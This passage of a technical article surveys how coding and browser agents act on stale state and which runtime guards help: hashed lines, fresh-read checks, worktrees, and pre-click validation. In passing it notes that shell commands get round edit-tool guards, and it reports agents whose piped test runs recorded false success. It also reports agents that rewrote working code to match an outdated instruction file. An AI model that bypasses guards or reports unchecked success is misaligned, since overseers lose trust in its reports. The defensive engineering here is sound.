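| Line 4 with the hash of `timeout = 30` | Refuses, because line 4 has a different hash |

If a file has changed, a bare line number can point to the wrong line, just as a message number can point to the wrong message in a mailbox, and the tool still reports success. Models also have trouble producing correct line numbers. The traditional format for describing a change, the unified diff, gives the line where each change starts and the number of lines it covers. Jayaraman (2026), in *How Coding Agents Edit Files*, explains that models miscount these, and that an error of one line can make standard patch programs reject the change. OpenAI's patch tool leaves line numbers out because the surrounding code is enough to identify the place, according to instructions that a user quoted in the forum thread *Responses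 API Patches function*.

Exact text replacement has spread for similar reasons. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of the source code of 13 coding agents, found it in five that different teams had developed independently. Some tools still use line numbers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, documents a text editor tool whose `insert` command adds text after a given line number. In the example, "insert after line 4" would put a new payment setting in the email section.

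The weakness of locating an edit by exact text is that the text may occur more than once, which causes errors even when nobody else touches the file. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) built 97 edits from known correct solutions, to rule out model mistakes, and applied them with a tool that replaces the first match. Eleven came out wrong, all because of duplicate text.

Requiring exactly one match prevents those errors, but a match can be unique and still be wrong. Suppose the colleague adds the search section and also lowers the payment timeout to 25. The text `timeout = 30` now occurs once, in the search section, so the tool accepts the edit and changes the search timeout. If the agent had included the line `[payment]`, the tool would have found no match and rejected the edit. The copied text should therefore include whatever identifies the right place, here the section heading.

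Some editing tools accept an inexact match between the text the agent wants to replace and the text in the file, because models often copy spaces or line breaks wrongly. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a tool that tries nine kinds of match in turn. One of them finds a block by its first and last lines and scores the lines in between for similarity, with a threshold of only 0.3 when there are several candidates. It could accept a block whose middle a colleague has just rewritten, and the edit would then overwrite the colleague's work.

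With line hashes, the model doesn't have to copy old text. *pi-hashline-edit*, RimuruW's extension for the coding agent Pi, puts a two-character hash on every line the agent reads, so line 4 might appear as `4#QM:timeout = 30`. The agent sends back `4#QM`, and the tool refuses the edit if that line's hash has changed. But identical lines have identical hashes. If the colleague had put the search section between the email and payment sections, line 4 would again read `timeout = 30`. `4#QM` would still match, and the tool would change the search timeout.

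A hash of the whole file, used as a version token, would catch this case, but it would also block the edit after any harmless change elsewhere in the file. Some file formats, such as Jupyter notebooks, offer a better option. A notebook keeps code and text in separate cells, each of which can have an ID, and Claude Code's notebook tool uses that ID to choose the cell.

### Guards that require a fresh read

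Many runtimes refuse an edit if the agent hasn't read the file, or if the file has changed since the agent read it. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces the description of an edit tool that requires the agent to have read the whole file in the current session. The runtime keeps a record of what the agent has read and updates it after every successful edit, so the agent can make several edits in a row without reading the file again.

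Claude Code's guard used to be stricter. *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files* describes an earlier version that compared the file's modification time with the time the agent read it. If the modification time was later and the agent had read the whole file, the guard also compared the contents, because cloud storage and virus scanners can update the time without changing what's in the file. If the contents differed, it refused the edit.

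According to Anthropic's reference for Claude Code's tools, newer models can currently edit a file they haven't read if reading it wouldn't need the user's permission. The edit tool also accepts an edit to a file that has changed since the last read, as long as the text to replace matches the current content exactly and only once. The result then includes a note that the file contains other changes, so that Claude rereads it before any edit that depends on the surrounding text. If the text doesn't match, or matches more than once, Claude has to reread the file before editing it.

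In effect, the new rule checks whether the text meets a condition, rather than whether the file has changed. This avoids many pointless refusals. For example, if the agent sends `[payment]` along with `timeout = 30`, the edit goes through safely despite the new search section. But if the colleague has also lowered the payment timeout to 25 and the agent sends only `timeout = 30`, the tool changes the search timeout, an edit the earlier guard would have refused. Claude sees the note about other changes only after the edit, with the result.

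A guard also has to exist in the software, not just in the model's instructions. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents. One, OpenCode, tells the model that its edit tool will return an error if the model hasn't read the file, but the tool has no code that tracks reads. Developers can test whether a guard works by changing a file between the agent's read and its edit.

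Even a strict guard covers only the edit tool, and an agent can also change files with shell commands. In the example, the usual command-line replacement, `sed -i 's/timeout = 30/timeout = 45/'`, would change both the search and the payment timeout without any check. Sometimes the agent is even directed to the shell. Claude Code's edit tool rejects files in certain older text encodings, and its error message includes instructions to use a shell command that preserves the encoding.

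The guard also checks only the file that the agent is editing. Suppose the agent reads `prices.py`, sees that a function returns an amount in dollars, and plans to call it in `invoice.py`. If a colleague changes the function to return cents before the agent makes that edit, the guard still allows the edit because `invoice.py` hasn't changed since the agent read it. The invoices are then wrong by a factor of 100.

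*AECP* (2026) describes a system in which several coding agents each register the shared functions and definitions they rely on. When one of these changes, the runtime marks the work that depends on it as stale, and each affected agent must read the new definition and register again before it can complete its task. The system protects only against changes to what the agents have registered.

### When the file has moved

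If an agent reads `src/config.py` and a colleague then moves it to `src/settings/config.py`, an edit that replaces exact text at the old path fails because the file is no longer there. OpenAI's documentation for its patch tool recommends reporting such a patch as failed, with a helpful message so that the model can recover.

Tools that write whole files are more dangerous, because they usually create a file if none exists. Claude Code's Write tool, for example, requires the agent to read a file first only if the file already exists. If the file has moved and the agent writes its revised version to the old path, the tool creates a new `src/config.py` and reports success. The program keeps using the file in the new folder, without the agent's change, and anyone who later searches for the setting will find two copies.

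If an agent tries to edit a path that doesn't exist, the edit tool reproduced in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* returns an error message that suggests using the tool that writes whole files. This helps an agent that wants a new file, but if the file has moved, the suggestion could lead the agent to create a new file at the old path. The runtime could distinguish the two cases by checking its record of which files the agent has read. If the agent has already read a file at that path, the runtime could refuse to create a new one and tell the agent to search for the old file's name or contents.

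An open file handle protects a program from a redirected path, but it is less useful to a coding agent. The handle still refers to the same file if somebody moves it. However, many editors save by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one, which leaves the handle pointing to the old version.

People, as well as agents, move files that an agent has already read. In *They share a disk* (2026), a developer who writes as PHP Boy Scout describes running up to a dozen agent sessions on one machine, with a simple alarm that reported whenever a previously clean project changed. In about a week it flagged five projects, and in each one a session was doing what the developer had asked. The developer had caused the unexplained deletions and renames by tidying folders by hand without telling the sessions.

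### Instruction files that describe an older project

Many projects contain a file of instructions for agents, usually `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, that lists the commands, folders and conventions to use. The runtime loads this file at the start of every session, so if a path in it is outdated, every agent that works on the project starts with a stale reference.

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) examines three outdated instructions from real projects. One was a test command, `pytest tests/ifds`, which stopped working in July 2026 when the developers moved the tests to another folder. The others were the location of a piece of code and a procedure for adding a component. The developers had edited the instruction files 2, 13 and 4 times after the moves without correcting these lines.

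The researchers gave Claude Code 22 bug-fixing tasks in these projects, each with an outdated instruction file, a corrected one, and one with the outdated line removed. They ran each version five to seven times with each of two models, for a total of 732 runs. Agents used the outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and the outdated procedure in 55 of 80. Agents never used the outdated code location in 84 runs, because no task needed it.

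In 130 of the 133 runs that used an outdated path, the agent found the right place, typically two calls later. The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the instruction file they had. In all 732 runs, no agent corrected the file or suggested a correction, and only 21 of the 133 final reports mentioned the problem, so the next session would run into it again. However, the task asked only for a bug fix, so the study doesn't show what an agent would do if also asked to report outdated instructions.

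The test command caused the most worrying error because its failure looked like success. The old folder no longer existed, so pytest, the program that runs the tests, found no tests and returned an error. But the agents had passed pytest's output through the `tail` command to shorten it. By default the shell reports only whether the last command in such a chain succeeded, so Claude Code recorded a success. In 19 of the 40 runs in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the outdated command, its first check of the fix ran no tests. This never happened with the corrected command.

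Removing the outdated line helped less than correcting it. With the line removed, agents still guessed the old folder from the structure of the code in 20 of 80 runs on the procedure tasks. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest that the runtime could check each path in the instruction file when it loads the file and flag those that don't exist, but they did not test this.

That check can't find an outdated convention, because following one produces no error. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the code consistently used another. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still followed the file in most choices. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the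 file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

Xu and Wu think this happens because the instruction file reaches the model as an instruction, while the code reaches it as tool output, which developers train models to treat as less authoritative. In a sentence added to the user's own instruction file, they told agents to follow the existing code when the documentation disagrees with it. Agents then followed the code in 91.4% of choices, and every test passed. But the instruction file was the outdated source in all 40 projects. If a team writes down a new convention before updating its code, agents that follow the added sentence would keep using the old convention.

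### Concord: correcting what the agent has already read

Guards that run when an agent writes to a file don't help when it answers a question or makes a plan from an outdated copy. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of a shop where orders of 100 or more qualify for free shipping. The agent reads the settings, someone lowers the threshold to 50, and a user asks about an order of 60. The agent wrongly says the order doesn't qualify.

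They define the problem formally. Let $o_i$ be the result the agent got when it read a resource $R$ at step $i$, let $C^j$ be the context before step $j$, and let $\mathrm{read}_j(R)$ be what a new read would return at that step. The old result is stale when

$$o_i \in C^j \;\wedge\; o_i \neq \mathrm{read}_j(R)$$

that is, when it is still in the context but no longer matches the resource.

The Concord system tracks where each tool result in the context came from. When the agent reads a file, Concord gives the result an identifier and records the path, the range of lines and a hash of the file's contents. It stores the link between result and file in both directions, so when a file changes, it can find every result that came from it, including results in the contexts of other agents.

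When a file changes, Concord checks whether the changed lines overlap with the lines the agent read. If the agent read lines $a$ to $b$ and the change affects lines $c$ to $d$, the two ranges overlap when $a \le d$ and $c \le b$. A change to line 150 doesn't invalidate a result that covers lines 1 to 20. Because lines can shift, Concord also searches the new version of the file for the passage the agent read. If it can't find the passage, it marks the result as invalid.

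Concord then compares the old text with the new. If the change is small, it replaces the old text in the context with the current text. A change counts as small if the two versions are at least 0.78 similar, or if they have the same length and differ in at most a fifth of their tokens (the units of text a model processes) or two tokens, whichever is greater. If the change is larger, Concord removes the old result from the context and tells the agent to read the file again.

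Liu and colleagues tested this on 40 questions from HotpotQA, a collection of questions whose answers require facts from several documents. They saved the documents as files, replaced one or more of the relevant facts with plausible false ones, and restored the original as soon as the agent had read a false version. The agent could search the files, read them and submit an answer, which counted as correct only if it matched the restored files.

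The experiment had five conditions. In the first, the old text stayed in the context. In the second, the agent received an alert that the file had changed. In the third, the agent had a tool that showed the change and had to use it before answering. The fourth used Concord, and in the fifth the files were correct from the start.

| Condition | Correct, Claude Sonnet 5 | Correct, GLM 5.2 | Correct, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 |
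|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old text left untouched | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 589,720 |
| Alert | 26 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 609,750 |
| Tool that shows the change | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 1,079,420 |
| Concord | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 502,596 |
| Files correct from the start | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 285,417 |

The alert helped mainly when it led the agent to read the file again. With GLM 5.2, the agent got 17 of 18 questions right when it read a file after the alert and 6 of 22 when it didn't. In office tasks too, warning a model has a different effect from showing it the current value.

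The test suits Concord well because each change affected a fact such as a name, date or number, and Concord can correct small changes like these in place. The test also measured only answers, since the agent had no tool for changing files. It shows that agents with Concord reported current facts, but not that they would put an edit in the right place or revise a plan they had already made.

The prototype detects only changes made through one patch tool, so it would miss edits a colleague saves from an editor. It also doesn't correct summaries or decisions that the agent has based on the old text. For example, if the agent has already noted that the order doesn't qualify for free shipping, that note stays wrong after Concord corrects the threshold.

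### Two agents and one staging area

Developers increasingly run several agents on the same project. Most projects use Git, which records the history of files as a series of commits. To make a commit, an agent runs `git add` to put its changes in a staging area, also called the index, and then runs `git commit` to record what is there. Each working folder has one staging area, so two agents in the same folder share it, which is easy to overlook.

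Suppose agents A and B share a Git staging area. A stages a file, and B stages another before A commits. A's commit then contains both files. If A has staged its next file by the time B commits, B commits that file instead of its own. This happens because a plain `git commit` records whatever is staged when it runs.

In *Git Worktrees for Parallel AI Agents*, Mikhalev (2026) measured how often one script's commit included another script's file. Two scripts each repeatedly created a file, staged it and committed it. With no pause between staging and committing, 19 of 382 commits contained the other script's file. With a 200-millisecond pause, all 333 did. In a longer test of 2,000 attempts without a pause, four files didn't end up in any commit.

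The test used scripts as the writers, not language models, so it doesn't show how often this happens to real agents. But an agent that stages and commits in separate calls usually leaves a gap much longer than 200 milliseconds, because the model runs in between. Running both commands in one call shortens the gap, and naming the files in the commit command keeps other staged files out of the commit.

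Mikhalev's main remedy is a Git worktree, a separate working folder with its own staging area and usually its own branch (a separate line of commits). In the same tests with one worktree per script, no commit contained the other script's file and no file was lost. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code also stops a session in a worktree from using its edit tools on the project's main folder. Worktrees still share some things, including Git's own data and, in most setups, any permission granted with "don't ask again".

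### What worktrees leave until the merge

Worktrees postpone conflicts until someone merges the branches. The conflicts then take work to resolve, but they are visible. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) replayed the merges of 747 pairs of proposed changes that agents had been working on at the same time. Git reported a conflict in 19.8% of pairs from the same kind of agent and in 41.7% of pairs from different kinds.

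A merge handles shifted lines better than an edit by line number does. It compares both versions with their common starting point, so it can identify each agent's changes even when line numbers have shifted. *Aegis OS* (2026), which gives each agent a private copy of the files, describes a case where one agent inserts three lines at the top of a file, another edits a function 40 lines below, and the system combines both changes automatically.

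A merge can also succeed but produce a broken program. In an example from *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026), one agent writes new code that calls a function named `wrap1`, while another renames that function to `bracket1`. Each version works on its own. The changes are in different parts of the file, so Git merges them without a conflict, but the combined program fails because `wrap1` no longer exists. If the first agent receives a message about the new name, it uses that name and the combined code works.

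Rerunning the tests on the merged code would catch the renamed function, but some conflicts lie outside the code. Hall (2026), in *AI agent collisions*, points out that agents with separate folders may still share a test database, cloud account or staging environment (a copy of the system for trying out changes). He recommends giving each agent its own where possible. Otherwise, only one agent at a time should make changes, and everyone should be able to see which one.

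### CoAgent: telling agents what changed

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to make such messages systematic for agents that work on the same live system. In one of its cases, agent A has to repair three services on a Kubernetes cluster that are running a faulty version of a program, and agent B has to set up a trial copy of one of these services. B reads which version the service uses and creates the copy with that version before A repairs the service. A works from a list it made before the copy existed, so the copy keeps the faulty version.

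The two agents never change the same object, so giving each its own set of objects to edit wouldn't help. If either had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up with the good version.

Locks would make B wait while A's model runs, and the optimistic method would discard B's work and make B start again. CoAgent sends B a notification with the new value. B decides whether its plan depends on that value and repairs only the affected part, here by changing the version of the copy. Concord rewrites earlier text in the context, but CoAgent adds the notification at the end, so the model can reuse the computation it has already done on the earlier text.

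If every agent notified every other, two agents could make each other recalculate forever. This would happen if one had to set $x$ to half of $y$ and the other had to set $y$ to half of $x$. CoAgent therefore puts the agents in order when they start, and each agent notifies only those after it. The result should be the same as if the agents had worked one after another in that order. When changes arrive in the wrong order, the runtime undoes and reapplies them, using an undo step that each tool prepares in advance.

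Lyu and colleagues tested the system on ten pairs of office and Kubernetes tasks that they had designed to conflict, with ten trials each:

| Method | Speed compared with one agent after the other | Tokens compared with one agent after the other |
|---|---|---|
| Locks | 1.04 times | Higher |
| Discard and start again | 0.93 times | 1.83 times |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | 1.15 times |

Without any coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. CoAgent's success rate was about 5% below that of running one agent after the other. In five of the 100 trials, an agent received the notification but misjudged whether it mattered for its task. The researchers used a relatively cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and expect stronger models to make this mistake less often.

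None of the tests involved editing code, although the design allows for files. CoAgent also needs every tool to declare what it reads and changes, which an ordinary shell command doesn't do, so Lyu and colleagues added a separate agent that builds suitable tools on request. Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, can't be undone, so CoAgent holds them back until every earlier agent has finished.

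## Screens that change before the agent clicks

Many programs offer no commands that an agent could call, so some agents use them through the screen, as a person would. The runtime takes a screenshot and sends it to the model. The model interprets the screenshot and returns the next action, such as "click at 610, 340", where the numbers give a position in pixels. The runtime passes the click to the operating system, takes a new screenshot, and repeats the process.

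A coding agent can send the text it expects to replace along with its edit. A click has only a position, and the computer delivers it to whatever is there when it arrives. The agent doesn't look at the screen while the model thinks, but web pages, chat windows and other programs keep updating it.

In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured the time between the runtime capturing a screenshot and sending the resulting input, using Claude Opus 4.6 on a Linux desktop. The ten tasks included managing files, typing commands and using a browser, and came from OSWorld, a collection of test tasks for agents that operate a computer. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Ten tasks are a small sample, and a faster model would lower the average, but the gap can't be shorter than the time the model needs to answer. The average is nearly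 four times the 1.70 seconds that Lilienthal and Hong measured between tool calls.

Jiang and colleagues found an everyday example on the home page of the business magazine Forbes. The page first shows its normal reading view, and a moment later an advertisement loads over part of the area a reader would click to continue. A person notices the advertisement and waits or closes it, but an agent that decided where to click based on the first view clicks the advertisement instead and ends up on the advertiser's page.

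If the screen changes just before a click and the agent opens the wrong page, it can see the mistake in the next screenshot and go back. A misplaced click on "Send" or "Pay" may be impossible to undo. Somebody who controls a web page, or another program on the same computer, can also change the screen on purpose.

### Ten browser agents on changing pages

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and on five real sites. The built pages changed on a fixed schedule, so that the change came after the agent looked at the page but before it acted.

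| What changes | Built pages | Real sites | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A pop-up covers a link; a rotating banner moves on; a late advertisement pushes an item down | Rotating banners on eBay and Amazon | 7 of 10 |
| Values | A ticket price rises; a share price drops after rising; an item sells out; a bid passes the user's limit | A share price on Yahoo Finance; the Bitcoin price on CoinMarketCap; a Google Sheets cell that others are editing | 10 of 10 |
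| Expiry | A one-time password runs out; a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out software) runs out | None | 10 of 10 |

Seven agents failed all fourteen cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, passed all five layout cases and failed the remaining nine.

These results show what happens when a page changes during the gap, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Some of the criteria are also strict. On Yahoo Finance, the agent had to report Apple's share price, and it failed if the price had moved by the time it answered. The price updates every few seconds while the market is open, so an agent that needs several seconds to answer will nearly always fail. The difference would matter to a user who has told the agent to buy below a certain price, but hardly to one who only wants to know the price.

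### Coordinates and element handles

A browser stores a page as a tree of elements, such as headings, links and buttons. Some agents receive a text version of this tree and choose what to click by sending a reference to an element, called an element handle. Playwright's *Snapshots* describes the text version that Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers, gives to agents. Each element in it has a short label, such as e10 for a checkbox called "Toggle Todo". The agent sends "click e10", and Playwright finds the checkbox wherever it is on the page.

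If a late-loading advertisement pushes that checkbox down by 200 pixels, a click at the old coordinates hits the advertisement, but "click e10" still reaches the checkbox. If the checkbox has disappeared, the tool finds no e10 and returns an error. Playwright's labels are valid only until the page changes, and the error for an outdated label includes a suggestion to take a new snapshot.

Three agents passed the layout cases because they click using the page's structure. The agent Midscene also reads that structure, but it converts its choice into screen coordinates before clicking, and it failed every layout case. Success in these cases therefore depended more on how an agent targets its click than on how it sees the page.

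A handle can still lead to the wrong thing, as a reused process number can. Many websites use React, a programming library that may reuse an existing element for new content. Playwright's *Handles* warns that a handle keeps pointing to its element even if React has since used that element for an entirely different component. A button labeled "Save draft" when the agent looked may be labeled "Send" when it clicks, and the click through the handle still succeeds.

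Playwright's documentation therefore discourages holding on to elements in this way and recommends locators. A locator stores a description, such as "the button with the text Submit", and the tool searches for a matching element at each use. According to Playwright's *Auto-waiting*, the tool clicks only if several checks pass:

- Exactly one element matches the description.
- The element is visible and enabled.
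- It has kept the same position and size for at least two consecutive animation frames, so it isn't moving.
- No other element would receive the click at that point.

If the checks don't pass within a time limit, the click fails. The check for other elements at the click point prevents the agent from clicking a pop-up that covers the intended link.

A runtime that clicks by coordinates could save the position of every element with each screenshot, look up which one the model aimed at, and check in the browser just before clicking whether that element is still there. But some programs, including many maps and games, draw their own surface and have no separate elements to look up, so the agent has only coordinates.

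An agent can click in the wrong place even when the screen hasn't changed. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026), a study of agents that work through graphical interfaces, attributes 26.3% of the failures it examined to tools that gave the agent false, outdated or unconnected information about the screen. One desktop agent, Clevrr-Computer, had a tool that always reported a display of 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever the real size, so its coordinates could be wrong.

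### When the button stays and the price changes

A handle to the right button doesn't help when the number next to it changes, as with the ticket whose price rose to 700 dollars. This is why the three agents that passed the layout cases still failed all seven cases with changed values.

Here the runtime has to check the value itself. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes such a check for payments that a person approves. The system records the approved recipient and amount, then compares them with the outgoing request just before the browser sends the payment. If either differs, the system stops the request and asks the person again. Because the system checks the request itself, it doesn't matter when the page changed.

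This works only if the request includes the amount. If a ticket shop's page sends only the ticket's number and the server looks up the current price, the agent has to read the total on a confirmation page before the last click. That would fail on the ticket page Jiang and colleagues built, because the page after the purchase button doesn't show the new price.

When the user has set a limit, as with the ticket, a predicate check such as "at most 600" works better than checking for "still 500", which would stop the purchase even if the price fell.

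### Watching the page while the model thinks

Jiang and colleagues built a more general guard, which they call pre-execution validation. When the agent takes its snapshot of the page, the guard sets the browser to start reporting changes. These are elements that appear, disappear or change size, changes to text, and changes to attributes that affect what an element does, such as a link's address or whether a button is disabled. The guard ignores cosmetic changes such as a new background colour.

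The reports collect in a queue while the model thinks. Just before the click, the guard checks the queue. If it is empty, the click goes ahead. Otherwise, the guard cancels the click and alerts the user that the page has changed.

They tested the guard on a sample agent from OpenAI, running each of the fourteen cases ten times and counting a case as a failure if any run went wrong. Without the guard, all fourteen cases failed. All fourteen also failed when they instead added a warning about page changes to the model's standing instructions, since the model still chose its action from the old view. With the guard, none failed. The guard added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, while the model took 5 to 15 seconds.

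A small gap remains between the check and the click because the browser runs them as separate commands. Jiang and colleagues measured it at about 0.13 seconds. In a stress test, they scheduled a page change for about when the click was due, and the check missed it in 2 of 1,000 trials with a fixed time and 3 of 1,000 with a random one.

A rough calculation shows what the guard gains and what it costs. Suppose a page changes at random moments, on average once every ten seconds. The chance of at least one change within $w$ seconds is

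$$1 - e^{-w/10}$$

If the model thinks for ten seconds, the chance that the page changes before the click is about 63%, so without a guard most clicks would be based on an outdated view. Of the clicks the guard lets through, only about 1.3% would be affected by a change in the last 0.13 seconds. But the guard would cancel 63% of clicks, so the agent would need 2.7 attempts on average to make one. If the page changed every three seconds on average, the agent would need about 28.

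Most screen changes have nothing to do with the agent's click. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshed ads and other moving parts can cause needless pauses and alerts, but they didn't measure how often. Other researchers have measured needless blocking for database writes. Jiang and colleagues also counted only wrong actions, not cancelled clicks, so a failure rate of zero doesn't show that the agent finished its tasks. If a one-time password expires, for instance, the guard can keep the agent from submitting it, but the user is still not logged in.

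The guard sees only what happens inside the web page. If a chat window opens on top of the browser, the page itself hasn't changed, and the click lands in the chat. For desktops, Xu compares screenshots instead. Just before a click, the runtime takes a new screenshot and makes three checks:

1. It compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click point with the same square in the old screenshot, using a standard measure of image similarity on which identical images score 1. Below 0.92, it cancels the click.
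2. It compares the rest of the screen, and cancels the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels have clearly changed.
3. It looks for new windows with a title that contains a word such as "alert" or "warning".

The three checks together take less than 0.1 seconds. In 30 harmless runs, they never cancelled a click, but those runs took place in a test system with little else going on. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, 0.2% is about 4,100 pixels, or a square of 64 by 64. An animated advertisement or an incoming message could easily change that many, and a playing video would at every step.

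The two image comparisons have the same trade-off as the line and file hashes in file editing. Comparing only the small square misses a price that changes elsewhere on the page, while comparing the whole screen also picks up harmless changes. Neither can detect a change that leaves the pixels the same, such as a button that now leads to a different page.

### Four events between the change and the click

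Both guards compare the screen at two moments, when the agent looked and when it is about to click. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, break the process down further to find out where an action goes wrong. They use four events:

- E, a change on the screen that matters for the task
- O, the moment when an observation, such as a screenshot, becomes available to the agent
- D, the moment when the decision becomes final and the agent can no longer alter the action
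- A, the moment when the application receives the action

In the formula from Jiang and colleagues, $t_c$ corresponds to O and $t_u$ to A, and D doesn't appear.

Suppose an agent has to click a balloon that drifts across the screen. Chen and Wang call the failure missed if the balloon comes and goes between two screenshots, so the agent never sees it. The failure is stale if a newer screenshot arrives before D but the agent still aims with the old one. It is invalidated if the aim was right at D but the balloon moves away before A, and late if the click arrives after the time allowed. This meaning of "stale" is narrower than usual, because an invalidated click also relies on a position the balloon has left.

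Each failure needs a different fix. In two runs on a page with a disappearing notification, 400 milliseconds passed between O and A, and both clicks failed. In one run, the notification vanished after D, so the click needed to reach the application faster. In the other, it vanished before D but still appeared in the agent's latest screenshot, so the agent needed more recent screenshots.

Chen and Wang ran their tasks under three conditions. In Paused runs, the screen waits while the agent thinks, as it does in many tests of such agents. In Replay runs, the agent receives the same changing screenshots as in a live run, at the same times, but an action that was right for the first screenshot still counts as correct. In Live runs, the action has to be right for the screen showing when it arrives.

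An agent that used one model to plan and another to find the target succeeded in 96% of Replay runs and 29% of Live runs. It received the same screenshots at the same times in both, so it failed in Live because the task moved on while it was thinking, not because the changing pictures confused it. These failures would not have shown up in a benchmark that pauses the screen.

Slow responses explain only some of these failures. When a notification disappeared after 4 seconds, an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B always succeeded in Paused and Replay but always failed in Live, because it took 5.3 seconds to respond. When a balloon moved at 8 pixels per second, the agent's success rate also fell from 100% to 0%, even though its clicks arrived within the time limit.

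To isolate the cause, Chen and Wang kept the model call, D and A the same and changed only which screenshot supplied the click position. At 4, 8 and 16 pixels per second, clicks always missed when aimed with the first screenshot and always hit when aimed with the latest screenshot before D.

Their controller, Chronotope, uses this result. It goes on taking screenshots while the model thinks, then checks the proposed action against the latest one. If the action still fits, Chronotope keeps it. If only the position or the text to be typed is out of date, it replaces that part without calling the model again. If the action itself no longer makes sense, it starts the model again. They compared these three responses with Qwen3.8-27B and counted the successes in 100 trials:

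| Task | Keep the action | Restart the model | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon moving at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon moving at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon that jumps once and then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code that changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Named balloon among other moving balloons | 0 | 0 | 99 |

When the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, restarting cut the success rate from 100% to 0%. Chen and Wang attribute this to the second model call, which added a delay of up to 6.1 seconds while the balloon kept moving. Updating the click instead took about a thousandth of a second.

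The perfect scores depend on software written for each task, such as a routine that can find the balloon in any screenshot. Chen and Wang describe their updates as task-specific and leave more general ones to future work. On DynaCU-Bench, a separate set of timed computer tasks, Chronotope succeeded in at most 49 of 100.

Updating the position doesn't help if the click arrives too late. Chronotope also cuts response time by 85.5% compared with Agent S3, an existing agent that uses the same model, mostly by having the model write less text before it acts. With 8 seconds to respond, Chronotope succeeded in every trial and Agent S3 in none. With 1 second, neither succeeded.

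### Aborting or re-aiming

When a runtime finds that the screen has changed, it can abort the click and have the agent look and think again, or it can re-aim by keeping the intended action and finding the target's new position. Aborting makes the model start over, so it works when the page changes once and then settles. If the page keeps changing, the agent may never get to click.

Re-aiming is fast, but it depends on a description of the target, and anything that fits the description can receive the click. The browser tool Playwright refuses an outdated label. Another browser tool for agents, agent-browser, used to fail in that situation but now searches for an element with the same role and name, such as a button called "Delete", according to NewReleases' *github vercel-labs/agent-browser v0.20.6*. This is useful when a page only redraws itself, because the new button does the same thing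 as the old one, but it is risky on a page with several buttons called "Delete".

Suppose a page lists invoice 1043 for 120 dollars and below it invoice 1044 for 900 dollars, each with an "Approve" button. A user asks the agent to approve 1043, and the page changes while the model is thinking:

| How the runtime finds the button | Invoice 1045 appears at the top | A colleague approves 1043 and its row disappears | The amount of 1043 rises to 1,200 |
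|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | Approves 1045 | Approves 1044 | Approves 1043 for 1,200 |
| Element handle | Approves 1043 | Refuses | Approves 1043 for 1,200 |
| First button called "Approve" | Approves 1045 | Approves 1044 | Approves 1043 for 1,200 |
| "Approve" in the row of 1043 | Approves 1043 | Refuses | Approves 1043 for 1,200 |
| "Approve" in the row of 1043, if the amount is still 120 | Approves 1043 | Refuses | Refuses |
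| No click after any change | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

Searching for a button by its name alone does no better than using the old coordinates. Requiring exactly one match would not help either, because once the colleague has approved 1043, the button for 1044 is the only one left. Including the invoice number in the description prevents the mix-up, just as the section heading did for the payment timeout. In Chen and Wang's test with several balloons, the instruction named the right one, and re-aiming hit it in 99 of 100 trials.

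The element handle in the table is safe only if the page doesn't reuse elements. If the page puts invoice 1044's data in the row that used to show invoice 1043, the handle points to the wrong invoice, as the coordinates do.

Re-aiming is also wrong when the change affects whether the agent should still take the action. In one of Chen and Wang's tasks, the agent has to follow a trading signal that switches from "buy" to "sell" while it is thinking. Finding the "Buy" button's new position would not help, because the agent now needs a different button. Similarly, if invoice 1043 has risen to 1,200 dollars, the agent should look again and perhaps ask the user.

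A third possibility is to keep the page from changing. *Show HN*, a developer's post on the forum Hacker News, describes a modified browser that freezes the page after each action. But freezing the page can't stop a colleague or a shop's server from changing the data behind it.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could offer a click that works like a conditional write, going through only if the target's identity, position, or attribute hash matches what the agent expects. This would close the remaining 0.13-second gap, but only for changes that the condition covers. To stop the approval of invoice 1043 at 1,200 dollars, the condition would have to cover the amount as well as the button.

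## Context summaries that lose which item was meant

An agent can lose track of its target even when no file, screen or mailbox has changed, because a context summary can leave out which item the user chose.

*Compaction*, in the documentation of the widely used agent OpenClaw, describes the usual procedure. When a session nears the limit of the context window (the amount of text the model can read at once), the runtime summarises the older messages and keeps the recent ones word for word. A language model writes the summary, often the same model that is doing the task.

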